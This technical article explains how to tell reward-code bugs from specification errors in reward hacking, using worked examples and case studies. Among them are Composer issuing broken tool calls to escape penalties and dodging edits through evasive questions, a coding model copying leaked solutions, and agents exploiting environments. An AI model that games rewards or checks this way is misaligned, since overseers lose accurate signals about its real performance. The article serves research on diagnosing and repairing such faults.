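# Implementation bugs and specification errors in reward hacking

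## The two places where a reward can go wrong

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change that flipped the sign of a language model's reward, so training pushed the model towards the text its human raters scored lowest. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

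In both failures, the computed reward rose while the behaviour went wrong. The people who trained the language model knew which reward they wanted, but their program computed its negative. The boat's program added up the game's score correctly, but the score was a poor stand-in for winning. Anyone repairing such a system needs to know which kind of fault it has, because the language model needed a corrected sign and the boat needed a reward that better matched winning.

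### Policies, returns and verifiers

Both systems learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do. Formally, a policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the world. After every action, the world moves to a new state and a program gives the robot a *reward*, which is a single number. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

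Some actions pay off only much later, so training pushes up a sum over the whole run, the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, ten points now count as 10, and ten points twenty steps from now count as about 1.2. One point at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Because chance usually affects both the policy and the world, researchers judge a policy π by its average return, which they call its *value* and write J(π).

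A language model fits the same scheme. The text so far is the state, the next piece of text is the action, and the reward often arrives only once, when the response is complete. Where a machine can check the response, a *verifier* supplies the reward. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) describes a verifier as software that receives a task, the model's response and a reference statement of what counts as right, and returns a reward. It might compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run tests on a program the model has written.

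A verifier can accept an incorrect response (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). Ray considers false positives the more direct route to reward hacking, because they allow some responses to earn full reward without solving the task.

The policy can end up in that region without access to the verifier's source code, because training samples responses, rewards them, and makes the high-reward ones more frequent. Ray imitated this process with a simple search that kept and mutated the response templates that scored well. On arithmetic tasks with a deliberately faulty verifier, the search finished with an average reward of 0.967, but a stricter checker passed only 0.154 of the responses. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, both figures were 0.762. These were toy tasks with templates in place of a language model, so they don't show how fast a real training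 run would go wrong. But the same mechanism applies to real training. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, the policy optimizes "the reward actually implemented", whatever the designer intended.

### Three levels and two gaps

Turning a designer's intent into a reward takes two steps. The *intent* is what the designer wants the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Someone first turns the intent into a *written specification*, which states in words or formulas what earns reward. Someone then turns the specification into *reward code*, the program that computes the reward during training.

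An *implementation bug* is a difference between the reward code and the written specification. A *specification error* is a difference between the written specification and the intent. An *exploit* is a particular behaviour that earns reward it should not earn because of either kind of error.

Let R_code, R_spec and R_intent stand for the rewards that the three levels assign to one and the same behaviour. Then

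R_code − R_intent = (R_code − R_spec) + (R_spec − R_intent)

The left side is the total error in the reward. The first bracket on the right is the implementation bug, and the second is the specification error. R_spec is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the identity holds for any values.

The brackets can have opposite signs. Dharna and colleagues mention a robot whose reward is for minimising visible clutter, and which may therefore hide things under tables. Suppose that such a robot faces ten toys on the floor. Its designer wants one point for each toy in the toy box, but has written down one point for each toy that a ceiling camera no longer sees. The robot puts four toys in the box and pushes six under the rug. The intent is worth 4 points for this run and the specification pays 10. What the robot receives depends on the code:

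| Reward code | R_code | Implementation bug (R_code − R_spec) | Specification error (R_spec − R_intent) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the specification | 10 | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Counts every toy twice | 20 | +10 | +6 | +16 |
| Ignores the part of the picture where the six toys lay | 4 | −6 | +6 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot receives the correct reward by luck, so someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the reward function was sound. If an engineer then noticed that the code crops the picture and corrected it, the reward for this run would rise from 4 to 10, and fixing the bug would create an exploit. The bug was also harmful before the fix, because a robot that put all ten toys in the box would have received only 4.

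The same split works for whole policies, because a return is a discounted sum of rewards and the differences add up in the same way. A small difference at each step can become a large difference in the return. An undeserved 0.1 points at every step, forever, adds 1 point to the return when γ = 0.9 and 10 points when γ = 0.99.

When a verifier gives only 0 or 1, each wrong verdict has exactly one of the two causes. Suppose it gives 1 to a response that deserves 0. If the written specification assigns that response 0, the code has a bug, and if it assigns 1, the specification is wrong. The two gaps can therefore never add up, but they can cancel. Suppose the answer to a sum is 42 and the designer wants a correct final answer, but the specification rewards any response containing the right number. A response that mentions 42 in passing and concludes with 43 deserves 0, but the specification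 assigns it 1. If a bug makes the code check only the last number in the response, the code gives 0, so the two mistakes together produce the right verdict.

Calling something a bug requires a written specification to compare the code with, and the verdict can change with the specification's wording. Ray ran an existing open-source answer checker, math-verify, on ten responses in which the correct value appeared in the prose but was not marked as the final answer. The checker accepted all ten. Ray counts these as false positives under a stricter rule that requires a marked final answer, and describes the result as a mismatch with that rule. Under a specification that requires only that the correct value appear, the same results would be correct, and any fault would be in the specification.

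Some teams write no specification apart from the code. For them the first bracket is zero by definition, and every exploit counts as a specification error, even one caused by a flipped sign. This is consistent but not very useful. A sentence or two of plain English saying what the reward is for and when it should be given is enough to give the word "bug" a meaning.

Some failures start outside the reward. Dharna and colleagues separate cases in which a model games its training signal from cases in which it breaks the constraints of its training environment and does something the developers thought impossible. An *environment fault* is a flaw in a simulator that lets a run succeed in the second way. The identity has no separate term for environment faults because it compares only what a given behaviour earns.

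### The formal definition of hackability

The standard mathematical definition has two levels where the account above has three. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from a fixed environment, a set of policies and two reward functions, and write J₁ and J₂ for the values that the two functions give to a policy. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

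J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ is an improvement under one reward and a deterioration under the other. If no two policies in the set are related this way, the pair of rewards is *unhackable*. In applications, one reward is the *proxy*, which is used in training, and the other is the true reward. Unhackability is a strict condition. Over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues point out that training on a hackable proxy will not necessarily find the bad policy.

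Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room, or [1, 1, 1]. A proxy of [1, 1, 0], which ignores the kitchen, is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy of [1, 0, 0] is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 point against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 point against 2).

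A house could have the proxy [1, 0, 0] because the owner wrote "one point for cleaning the attic" and the programmer coded exactly that. It could also have this proxy because the owner wrote "one point for each clean room" but the programmer's loop over the rooms stopped after the first. The definition classifies both houses the same way because their numbers are identical, even though the first needs a new specification and the second needs a corrected loop. No refinement of the two-way comparison could tell them apart, because the written specification is not one of its inputs.

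Applying the definition twice, once to the code and the specification and once to the specification and the intent, helps but can still miss an exploit, because unhackability is not transitive, as Skalse and colleagues note. Suppose the robot with the toys has only three possible policies: box the toys, hide them, or do nothing. These are worth 1, 0 and 0 under the intent, 1, 1 and 0 under the specification, and 1, 2 and 0 under a buggy program. The specification only introduces a tie between boxing and hiding, and the program only breaks it, so neither reverses the ranking it is compared with. Each fault therefore passes the test by itself, but together they make the program rank hiding above boxing, which reverses the intent's ranking.

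More recent theory also uses only two terms. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), for instance, derives conditions under which training favours hacked responses over correct ones that earn the same reward from a fixed verifier. Why the verifier accepts the hacked response doesn't affect those conditions, but it does affect how to fix the problem.

People who test AI models often use "reward hacking" more loosely, to mean any cheating on a task set in a prompt, even though the model receives no reward at that point. An example is making a program's tests pass without writing a working program. A faulty training reward is a likely source of this habit, but a model might also pick it up from its training text, so such cheating does not prove that any reward was wrong.

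### Verification and validation

The idea that a reward can fail in its code as well as its design goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for research on accidents in machine learning. In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe formal objectives as attempts to capture a designer's informal intent, and write that these objectives, "or their implementation", can be "gamed" by solutions that are valid only in a literal sense. One of their examples is an agent that finds a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming mistake that lets data spill into memory reserved for something else. They also give an example of a flawed design, in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes shuts its eyes.

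Amodei and colleagues put little emphasis on the difference between implementation bugs and specification errors. They classify reward hacking as a problem of wrong objective functions, although a buffer overflow hardly fits that category. The difference matters more in their discussion of remedies. They write that careful engineering might prevent "some kinds" of hacking, and their example is the buffer overflow. By careful engineering they mean practical testing, mathematical proofs about parts of the program and isolation of the agent from its reward signal. Proving that the robot's code correctly rewards it for seeing no messes would not stop the robot from shutting its eyes. They add that even implementation errors may never be eliminated completely, because some physical device has to compute the reward and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it.

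Engineers outside machine learning have had names for the two checks for decades. NASA's systems engineering handbook uses *verification* to mean proof that a product complies with its requirements, down to each "shall" statement, and *validation* to mean evidence that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Applied to a reward, verification compares the code with the written specification to look for implementation bugs. Validation compares what gets rewarded with what the designers want.

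NASA validates a product only after it has passed verification, and lists poor verification among the reasons why validation can fail. A reward that produces bad behaviour has failed validation, but the fault could be in either the code or the specification. If the code has passed thorough verification, the specification is the more likely source. For products that pass verification but fail validation, NASA's handbook mostly advises talking to users early and writing down how they will use the product.

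Validation cannot be purely mathematical, because one side of the comparison, the intent, is not mathematical. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter on the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, explains that what any program "is intended to do" is an informal notion and must partly remain one, though engineers capture as much of it as they can in the specification. R_intent is informal in the same way. Nobody can look it up, but people can usually say whether a toy under the rug should count.

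Rewards are harder to validate than most products in that training amounts to a search for ways to satisfy a requirement while defeating its purpose. Spacecraft operators, for example, do not look for such loopholes. Because training does, Amodei and colleagues describe the relation between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial.

### General-purpose and restricted specification languages

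How much anyone can prove about a reward depends partly on the language it is in. A general-purpose language, such as Python, can express any computation. A reward for a robot that delivers coffee might read:

`reward = 1.0 if delivered and not spilled else 0.0`

The line is easy to read, but the code that sets `delivered` and `spilled` can do anything a program can do, and no automatic method can decide for every Python program whether it will ever pay for a spill. A restricted language gives up some of that expressive power so that such questions have answers. Linear temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another in time, is an example, and the same task in it is:

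`F delivered & G !spilled`

F means "at some point", G means "at every point" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the formula requires that the coffee arrives at some point and that the robot never spills it. Given a model of the task with finitely many states, a program can check whether any run satisfies the formula and whether two formulas ever disagree. But the logic can't express many things a designer might want to reward, such as an accurate summary of an article, unless somebody supplies a yes-or-no signal for "accurate" from outside it.

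## How to tell which fault an exploit used

Whoever finds an exploit usually has one odd run and a high score to start from. To locate the fault, they need to know what that same run is worth in the code, under the written specification and in the designers' own judgement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Save the run and its score. The record should hold everything the policy saw and did, the versions of the reward code and the environment, and the random seed, so that someone can replay it.
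2. Give the run and the written specification to someone who has not read the reward code, and ask what the run should score.
3. Compare that score with the code's score.
4. Ask the designers what the run deserved, and compare their verdict with the score from step 2.

| What the team finds | Fault | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| The code's score differs from the specification's score | Implementation bug | The reward code |
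| The two scores agree, but the designers reject the run | Specification error | The written specification, then the code |
| The run used something the simulated world should not allow | Environment fault | The simulator or the software around it |
| The reward was right, but the policy learned another aim | Goal misgeneralization | The range of situations in training |

The scorer in step 2 should not know the code, because most specifications are ambiguous somewhere and a reader who knows the code will tend to resolve the ambiguity the way the code does. Sometimes the scorer can't give a score because the specification doesn't cover what the run did, which means the specification is incomplete. A team with two verifiers for the same specification can automate part of this work by running both on many generated responses, but one careful reader is enough for a single exploit.

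Several rows can apply at once, as with the robot that pushed six toys under the rug while its code ignored that part of the picture. Step 3 reveals the bug because the code gave 4 points where the specification gives 10. Step 4 reveals the specification error because the designer would have given only 4.

An older method compares the reward directly with what the designers want, without using the written specification. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each of their small test environments a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures the behaviour they wanted. They call a problem one of specification if the reward differs from this function, and one of robustness if the two match but the agent still behaves badly. This method is quick and repeatable, but it classifies both a flipped sign and a badly chosen goal as specification problems.

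Somebody has to notice an exploit before anyone can tell which fault it used, and the training reward won't reveal the exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises logging real measures of task performance separately from the reward.

### Faults in the environment

Scores alone are not enough to distinguish an environment fault from a specification error. In both cases, the code may give the same high score that the specification calls for, even though the designers reject that score.

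*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training language models to do software work, describes tasks in which the model had to write code that already existed elsewhere in finished form. The people who built the environment had left copies of that code where the model could find them. In one early training run, the model recovered such copies in 12.33% of all its attempts on one family of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned any reward. The tests passed, so the reward code gave a reward, and a specification that asked for passing tests would have done the same. These attempts were illegitimate because the finished code should not have been available to the model.

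The team removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files against tampering. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar fault in training a commercial coding model, where leftover files let the model reconstruct parts of the code deleted for the task. Programs that bypass their testing software also exploit flaws around the reward.

Most training environments imitate something, so a good check is whether the run would also have worked in the thing they imitate. A coding agent that copies a finished feature from a cache fails this check, because a user who asks for a new feature doesn't have a finished copy. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game *Doom* inside a neural network that had learned to predict the game. The agent found ways of moving that made the network predict wrongly,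 so the monsters never fired. Playing the same policy in the real game would have exposed this, but examining the reward would not, because the goal was survival and the agent did survive.

Some environments don't imitate anything specific, so the team has to work out what the designers assumed about the simulated world, preferably from notes that predate the exploit.

### A correct reward and the wrong aim

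Sometimes the code matches the specification and the specification matches what the designers want in every run, but the trained system still does the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define *goal misgeneralization* as when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

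This is not an exploit by the definitions used so far. A run that skips the coin earns zero, as everybody agrees it should. The sign is therefore skilled behaviour combined with a score that is low at all three levels. An agent that falls into the lava also scores badly, but because it lacks ability.

To confirm the diagnosis, the team has to separate two things that training always kept together, such as the coin and the end of the level, and see which one the policy follows. The team also needs a baseline, because an agent can reach the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent was not seeking the coin, and could jump up and down forever at the end of the level with the coin behind it.

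The repair changes the training levels and keeps the reward the same. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere.

Language models can fail the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. The reward was right for every example, but a model could earn the same reward by choosing A as by solving the problem. On test problems with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored about 67% if it had also trained on shuffled answers. After training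 on the biased set, it chose A about 99% of the time and scored about 26%, close to guessing. Some larger models kept most of their accuracy after training on the biased set.

One of their checks is a good example to follow when diagnosing a fault. They gave the model a choice between a harmful option and honest work, then swapped the options' positions without changing the wording. The biased model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This was a single prompt, but it shows that the model was choosing by letter, not content. Repair was harder than in CoinRun. After 200 more training steps on shuffled answers, two of the model's three training runs still chose A on about 84% of a small set of questions from other subjects.

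The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the developer supplies an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, from goal misgeneralisation. This scheme has no separate category for coding errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can also occur together, when a system learns from an imperfect objective and then generalises badly from it. Repairing the reward would then fix only the misspecification.

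### When nobody wrote a specification

If a team's only specification is the code, then in step 3 it compares the code with itself and can't find a difference. The diagnosis then depends on what the designers wanted, which the team has to infer from design documents, messages, code comments and tests written before the exploit appeared.

Tests are often the most useful evidence of what the programmer intended, because a test specifies the score a particular run should get. Comments also help. If the comment above a loop reads "one point for each clean room" and the loop stops after the first room, the team can reasonably call that a bug. But comments go out of date, and a programmer may have written a test by copying the code's output, in which case the test shows what the code did rather than what it was meant to do.

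Ideally, somebody drafts the recovered specification and the designers agree to it before they see how the exploit scores. Otherwise it is easy to write a rule that happens to forbid this one exploit and then blame the code for not following it. If the documents don't settle the case, the team should record it as unspecified and start the repair by writing the missing rule.

### Two exploits in Cursor's training

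Two exploits from 2026 show how much identifying the fault depends on the written rule. Cursor sells a code editor with its own AI model, Composer, which it trains partly on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to do things such as read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for them.

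Training can encourage broken calls even though it discards them. Suppose that success earns +1 and failure earns −1, and that Composer solves a certain task one time in five. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses become more likely, including broken calls, which receive no penalty. On a task that Composer solves four times in five, an honest attempt averages +0.6 and broken calls become rarer. These numbers are invented, but they produce the pattern that Cursor saw.

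Cursor repaired this by including broken calls as negative examples. Was it an implementation bug or a specification error? That depends on a rule that Cursor's account does not give:

| What the written rule said | Fault |
|---|---|
| Every failed task counts against the model | Implementation bug: the code dropped some failures |
| Discard runs that fail because of a server fault | Implementation bug: the code also dropped the model's own mistakes |
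| Discard every run with an invalid tool call | Specification error: the code did what the rule said |
| Nothing about invalid calls | Specification error: the rule was incomplete |

*Maco-RL* gives an example of a usable rule in a written table, which excludes runs from training if the infrastructure failed. If the model runs out of time or steps on an assistant task, the run scores zero and is still used in training. In a later stage of training, each malformed tool call on those tasks also deducts 0.1 points and ends the run. If Cursor had been working from that table, its discarded calls would plainly have been a bug.

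The case also shows why discarded runs need to be saved for step 1. The pipeline threw away exactly the runs that used the exploit, so a team that saved only its training data would have nothing to examine.

In the second exploit, part of Composer's reward came from its edits to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. With the same invented numbers, an edit that has a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and a question is worth 0. Asking therefore scores higher even when the request is clear but difficult. Jackson and colleagues write that because of a "quirk" in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses", and that editing would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward. They noticed the trend through monitoring and fixed it.

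This looks more like a specification error. Cursor wanted questions when a prompt was ambiguous, and a rule that scores edits can't distinguish necessary questions from evasive ones. But "quirk" could also describe a coding mistake, so without seeing the rule, we can only call this diagnosis probable.

One saved run would not have been enough to identify the fault either, because a single clarifying question can be reasonable. The fault is visible only in how often Composer asks. The team would have to save a batch of runs, have someone mark which requests were clear, and run the procedure on those.

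### Sorting faults by their repair

Dharna and colleagues instead sort their cases largely by the fix. They place the flaw in the reward if the fix is to change what the agent is rewarded for, and in the environment if the fix is to change the environment. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", and two of their own cases illustrate this.

In one case, researchers were training agents to command small armies in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The rewards rose, but the agents had only learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought quite well. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over, so the case counts as an environmental weakness. Dharna and colleagues note that it would count as an exploit of the reward if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for the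 handover.

The other case is a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated world without edges. The hiders had a head start and learned to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever. The researchers added walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it. Because they changed both the environment and the reward, the case could have gone in either category. Dharna and colleagues put it under the environment.

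So the same exploit changes category depending on which repair someone chooses. The criterion can sort finished cases, but it can't help anyone choose a repair, because it can't be applied until they have chosen one. The procedure above can be applied first. If asked before training, the StarCraft designers would surely have said that the agents must command their own units throughout. The environment didn't enforce this, and a reward for winning didn't depend on it. Both the environment row and the specification row apply, so the team has two places to make a repair.

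Changing the boundary is a safer repair than penalizing the handover, because it works whatever the win rates are. The right size for a penalty depends on those rates, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose a win earns 1 point, the agents win 20% of their battles by themselves, and the built-in AI wins 90% for them. The penalty then has to exceed 0.7 points to make leaving the area worse than staying. If the agents later win more often by themselves, a smaller penalty is enough.

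### Whether the boundary matters

Since the boundary between implementation bugs and specification errors is so fuzzy, one could object that it isn't worth drawing. The policy optimizes whatever reward the computer actually runs, and the training algorithm receives a number with no record of where an error came in. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) strengthen this objection by counting the training environment as part of the task specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem was "a failure of abstraction" rather than the simulator's bug, since the designers had assumed something false about the physics. For the same reason, a system that manages real traffic could exploit a security hole in the road network's software.

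The location of the fault determines who must change what. A programmer can correct a loop without consulting anybody, but only the designers can decide whether a toy under the rug should count as put away. Whoever builds the environment must fix a leaked file, and whoever chooses the training data must fix an aim learned from too narrow a set of situations. An environment fault often begins as a false assumption, so a team that fixes the simulator should also ask whether the deployed system relies on the same assumption.

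The fault's location also shows what else it affects. An implementation bug affects the programs that contain the faulty code. A specification error will reappear in every program written from that specification, and an environment fault can spoil every reward used in that environment.

A wrong diagnosis could let an exploit return after it has been fixed. Suppose Cursor's written rule did say to discard invalid tool calls, and a programmer changed only the code. The exploit would stop, but the code would now contradict the rule, and the next person to rebuild the pipeline from the rule would bring the exploit back. The diagnosis matters much less where either of two repairs would work, as in StarCraft.

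### Testing whether a diagnosis helps

The reply depends on the assumption that knowing the fault helps people repair it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) presents the design and hypotheses for an experiment that could measure this, but leaves the first trial to a later paper.

In one planned experiment, researchers will break reinforcement learning agents on purpose and give each one to an AI coding agent to repair. The coding agent may use a method that explains the broken agent's behaviour, for instance by splitting its reward into parts or showing which inputs drove a decision. It can use the method repeatedly to test one guess after another. A separate, sealed copy of the environment then scores the repaired agent.

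The planned faults go well beyond reward code. In a small grid with treasures worth 10 points and 1 point, one fault cuts the large treasure's value to 1.5 points. Another adds a penalty for each step, so that the agent hovers near small treasures. In a simulated data centre, one fault makes a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, and another makes an agent trained on summer weather work in winter.

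One planned fault, setting the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99, fits no row of the table. At 0.3, a 10-point treasure five steps away is worth 10 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.02, less than the 0.3 that a 1-point treasure one step away is worth. At 0.99, they are worth about 9.5 and 0.99. The reward and the environment are both right, but a setting of the training algorithm is wrong, so a team that finds none of the faults in the table should also check the algorithm's settings.

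The score for a repair is

(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where the three values are the agent's performance after the repair, before it, and without any fault. If the broken agent scores 20, the sound one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair earns 60/80 = 0.75. The main score stays between 0 and 1, but the researchers will also report the unlimited figure, because a repair that makes the agent worse would otherwise look the same as one that does nothing. They plan at least six attempts for each combination of fault and method.

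The most useful parts of the design here are its two controls, a coding agent that gets no explanation method and another that gets a plain description of the fault. The difference between their scores would show how much a correct diagnosis helps. Rachum and colleagues expect that even the agent that knows the fault will sometimes fail to repair it perfectly, because repairing a fault can be harder than finding it. They also expect that different explanation methods will help with different faults, and that at least one will do harm by pointing to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

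The earlier studies they cite have had mixed results so far. In a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, non-experts examined an agent that played *Space Invaders* but could not see its own ship's position. Altered game screens that showed what the agent responded to raised the share who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. But in a 2023 benchmark by Mills and colleagues, one language model had to predict another's behaviour, and no explanation method worked better than giving no explanation. Neither study measured repairs.

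## Sign errors and unhandled cases in reward code

A wrong sign is about the smallest mistake a reward program can contain, but an accident at OpenAI in 2019 showed how much damage it can do. The team was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations of each passage, and the team used these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives any continuation a score r. The team then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to produce continuations with high scores.

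The score alone was not enough. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* includes samples from a trial in which the score was the only reward, and they are strings of cheerful words such as "easily easily easily!" The labellers judged only style, so something else had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

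objective = average of r − β × KL(π, ρ)

Here ρ is the original model and π is the model in training. KL(π, ρ), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the texts y that π writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π writes things that ρ would rarely have written. The number β sets the price of each unit of divergence. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

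π(y) is proportional to ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

A bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward used to train GPT-2. The labellers' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the reward model gave it very low scores. The flipped sign turned these into high rewards, and GPT-2 soon wrote nothing but explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

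### Why the text stayed fluent

An invented example with three possible continuations and β = 0.25 shows what the flip does. Dividing by β multiplies each score by 4, so the correct objective multiplies the three original probabilities by exp(4) ≈ 55, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003. The flipped reward multiplies them by exp(−4) ≈ 0.018, 1 and exp(8) ≈ 2,981. After rescaling to add up to 100%, the best policies are:

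| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Correct sign | Reward flipped, penalty intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.90 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.06% |
| Neutral | 0.09 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −2 | below 0.001% | 99.6% |

The explicit continuation is initially 90 times rarer than the cheerful one but becomes dominant. It is ordinary English because the penalty still works and the original model sometimes wrote such text.

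If the bug had also reversed the penalty, the objective would have rewarded the model for moving away from ordinary language. A model that always writes the same continuation y would then score −r(y) + β × ln(1/ρ(y)). For the explicit text, this is 2 + 0.25 × 4.6 ≈ 3.2. A string of random characters with r(y) = 0 that the original model would write once in a trillion attempts would score higher, at 0.25 × 27.6 ≈ 6.9. With the penalty intact, the same string would lose 6.9 points and practically never appear.

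The OpenAI team writes that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". This makes sense if the first flip reversed the combined reward, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign. With both flips, the model produced what the team calls "maximally bad output" rather than incoherent text.

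The instruction about explicit text was sensible, and because the reward model had learned it well, the run with the flipped sign had a clear target. A vaguer reward would have produced a less offensive model. OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the same account. It also describes a different failure, in which summarizers trained with a correctly signed reward learned to copy. It suggests a safeguard borrowed from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. With a similar mechanism, a labeller who suddenly saw only explicit text could have stopped the training.

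### Flipped verdicts

For a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, one number shows how much of the training signal survives its mistakes. Let a be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

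J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this Youden's index. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) use it to predict the effect of errors that depend only on whether a response is correct.

The difference matters because common training methods compare each response with other responses to the same question. They subtract the group's average reward, so anything that every response earns drops out. Suppose that a quarter of a large group is correct, a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. Correct responses earn 0.7 on average, wrong ones 0.2, and the whole group 0.325. Training therefore pushes correct responses up by 0.375 and wrong ones down by 0.125. A perfect verifier would have given 0.75 and 0.25, so J = 0.5 has halved both pushes. (Some methods also divide by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the pushes but not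 their direction.)

A program that inverts every correct verdict accepts all wrong answers and rejects all correct ones, so a = 1, b = 1 and J = −1. It trains a model towards wrong answers as strongly as a perfect verifier trains it towards correct ones. A coin toss has J = 0 and provides no training signal. Real verifiers usually have a J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to the MATH-500 mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.90. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.50.

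J predicts what happens in training reasonably well, with some large exceptions. Rad and colleagues, one of the teams in the survey, derived that a model should learn at a speed proportional to J when J is positive and collapse when J is negative, and their experiments on writing programs agreed. Lv and colleagues tested two open models by reversing the rewards on some questions. With 40% reversed, so that J = 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The kind of error also matters. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

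J is also an average, so it can stay high even when one part of the code has a sign error. Suppose a programmer reverses the verdict only for geometry problems, which make up a tenth of the training set. Overall J is still 0.8, but for geometry it is −1. Since a model can easily tell geometry from algebra, it can learn to fail at geometry while improving at everything else. Lv and colleagues reversed the verdict on 40% of questions and did little damage, presumably because those questions had nothing in common that a model could recognise.

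### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of error. An error is *random* if, among equally correct responses, its occurrence does not depend on the question or the response. An error is *systematic* if it depends on what the question or the response contains. A policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error, but it has nothing to learn from a random one.

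Most bugs in reward code are systematic, because a program usually treats the same input the same way every time. (A test that sometimes times out on a busy machine is an exception.) So the finding that training tolerates a lot of random noise gives little reason to expect it to tolerate a bug.

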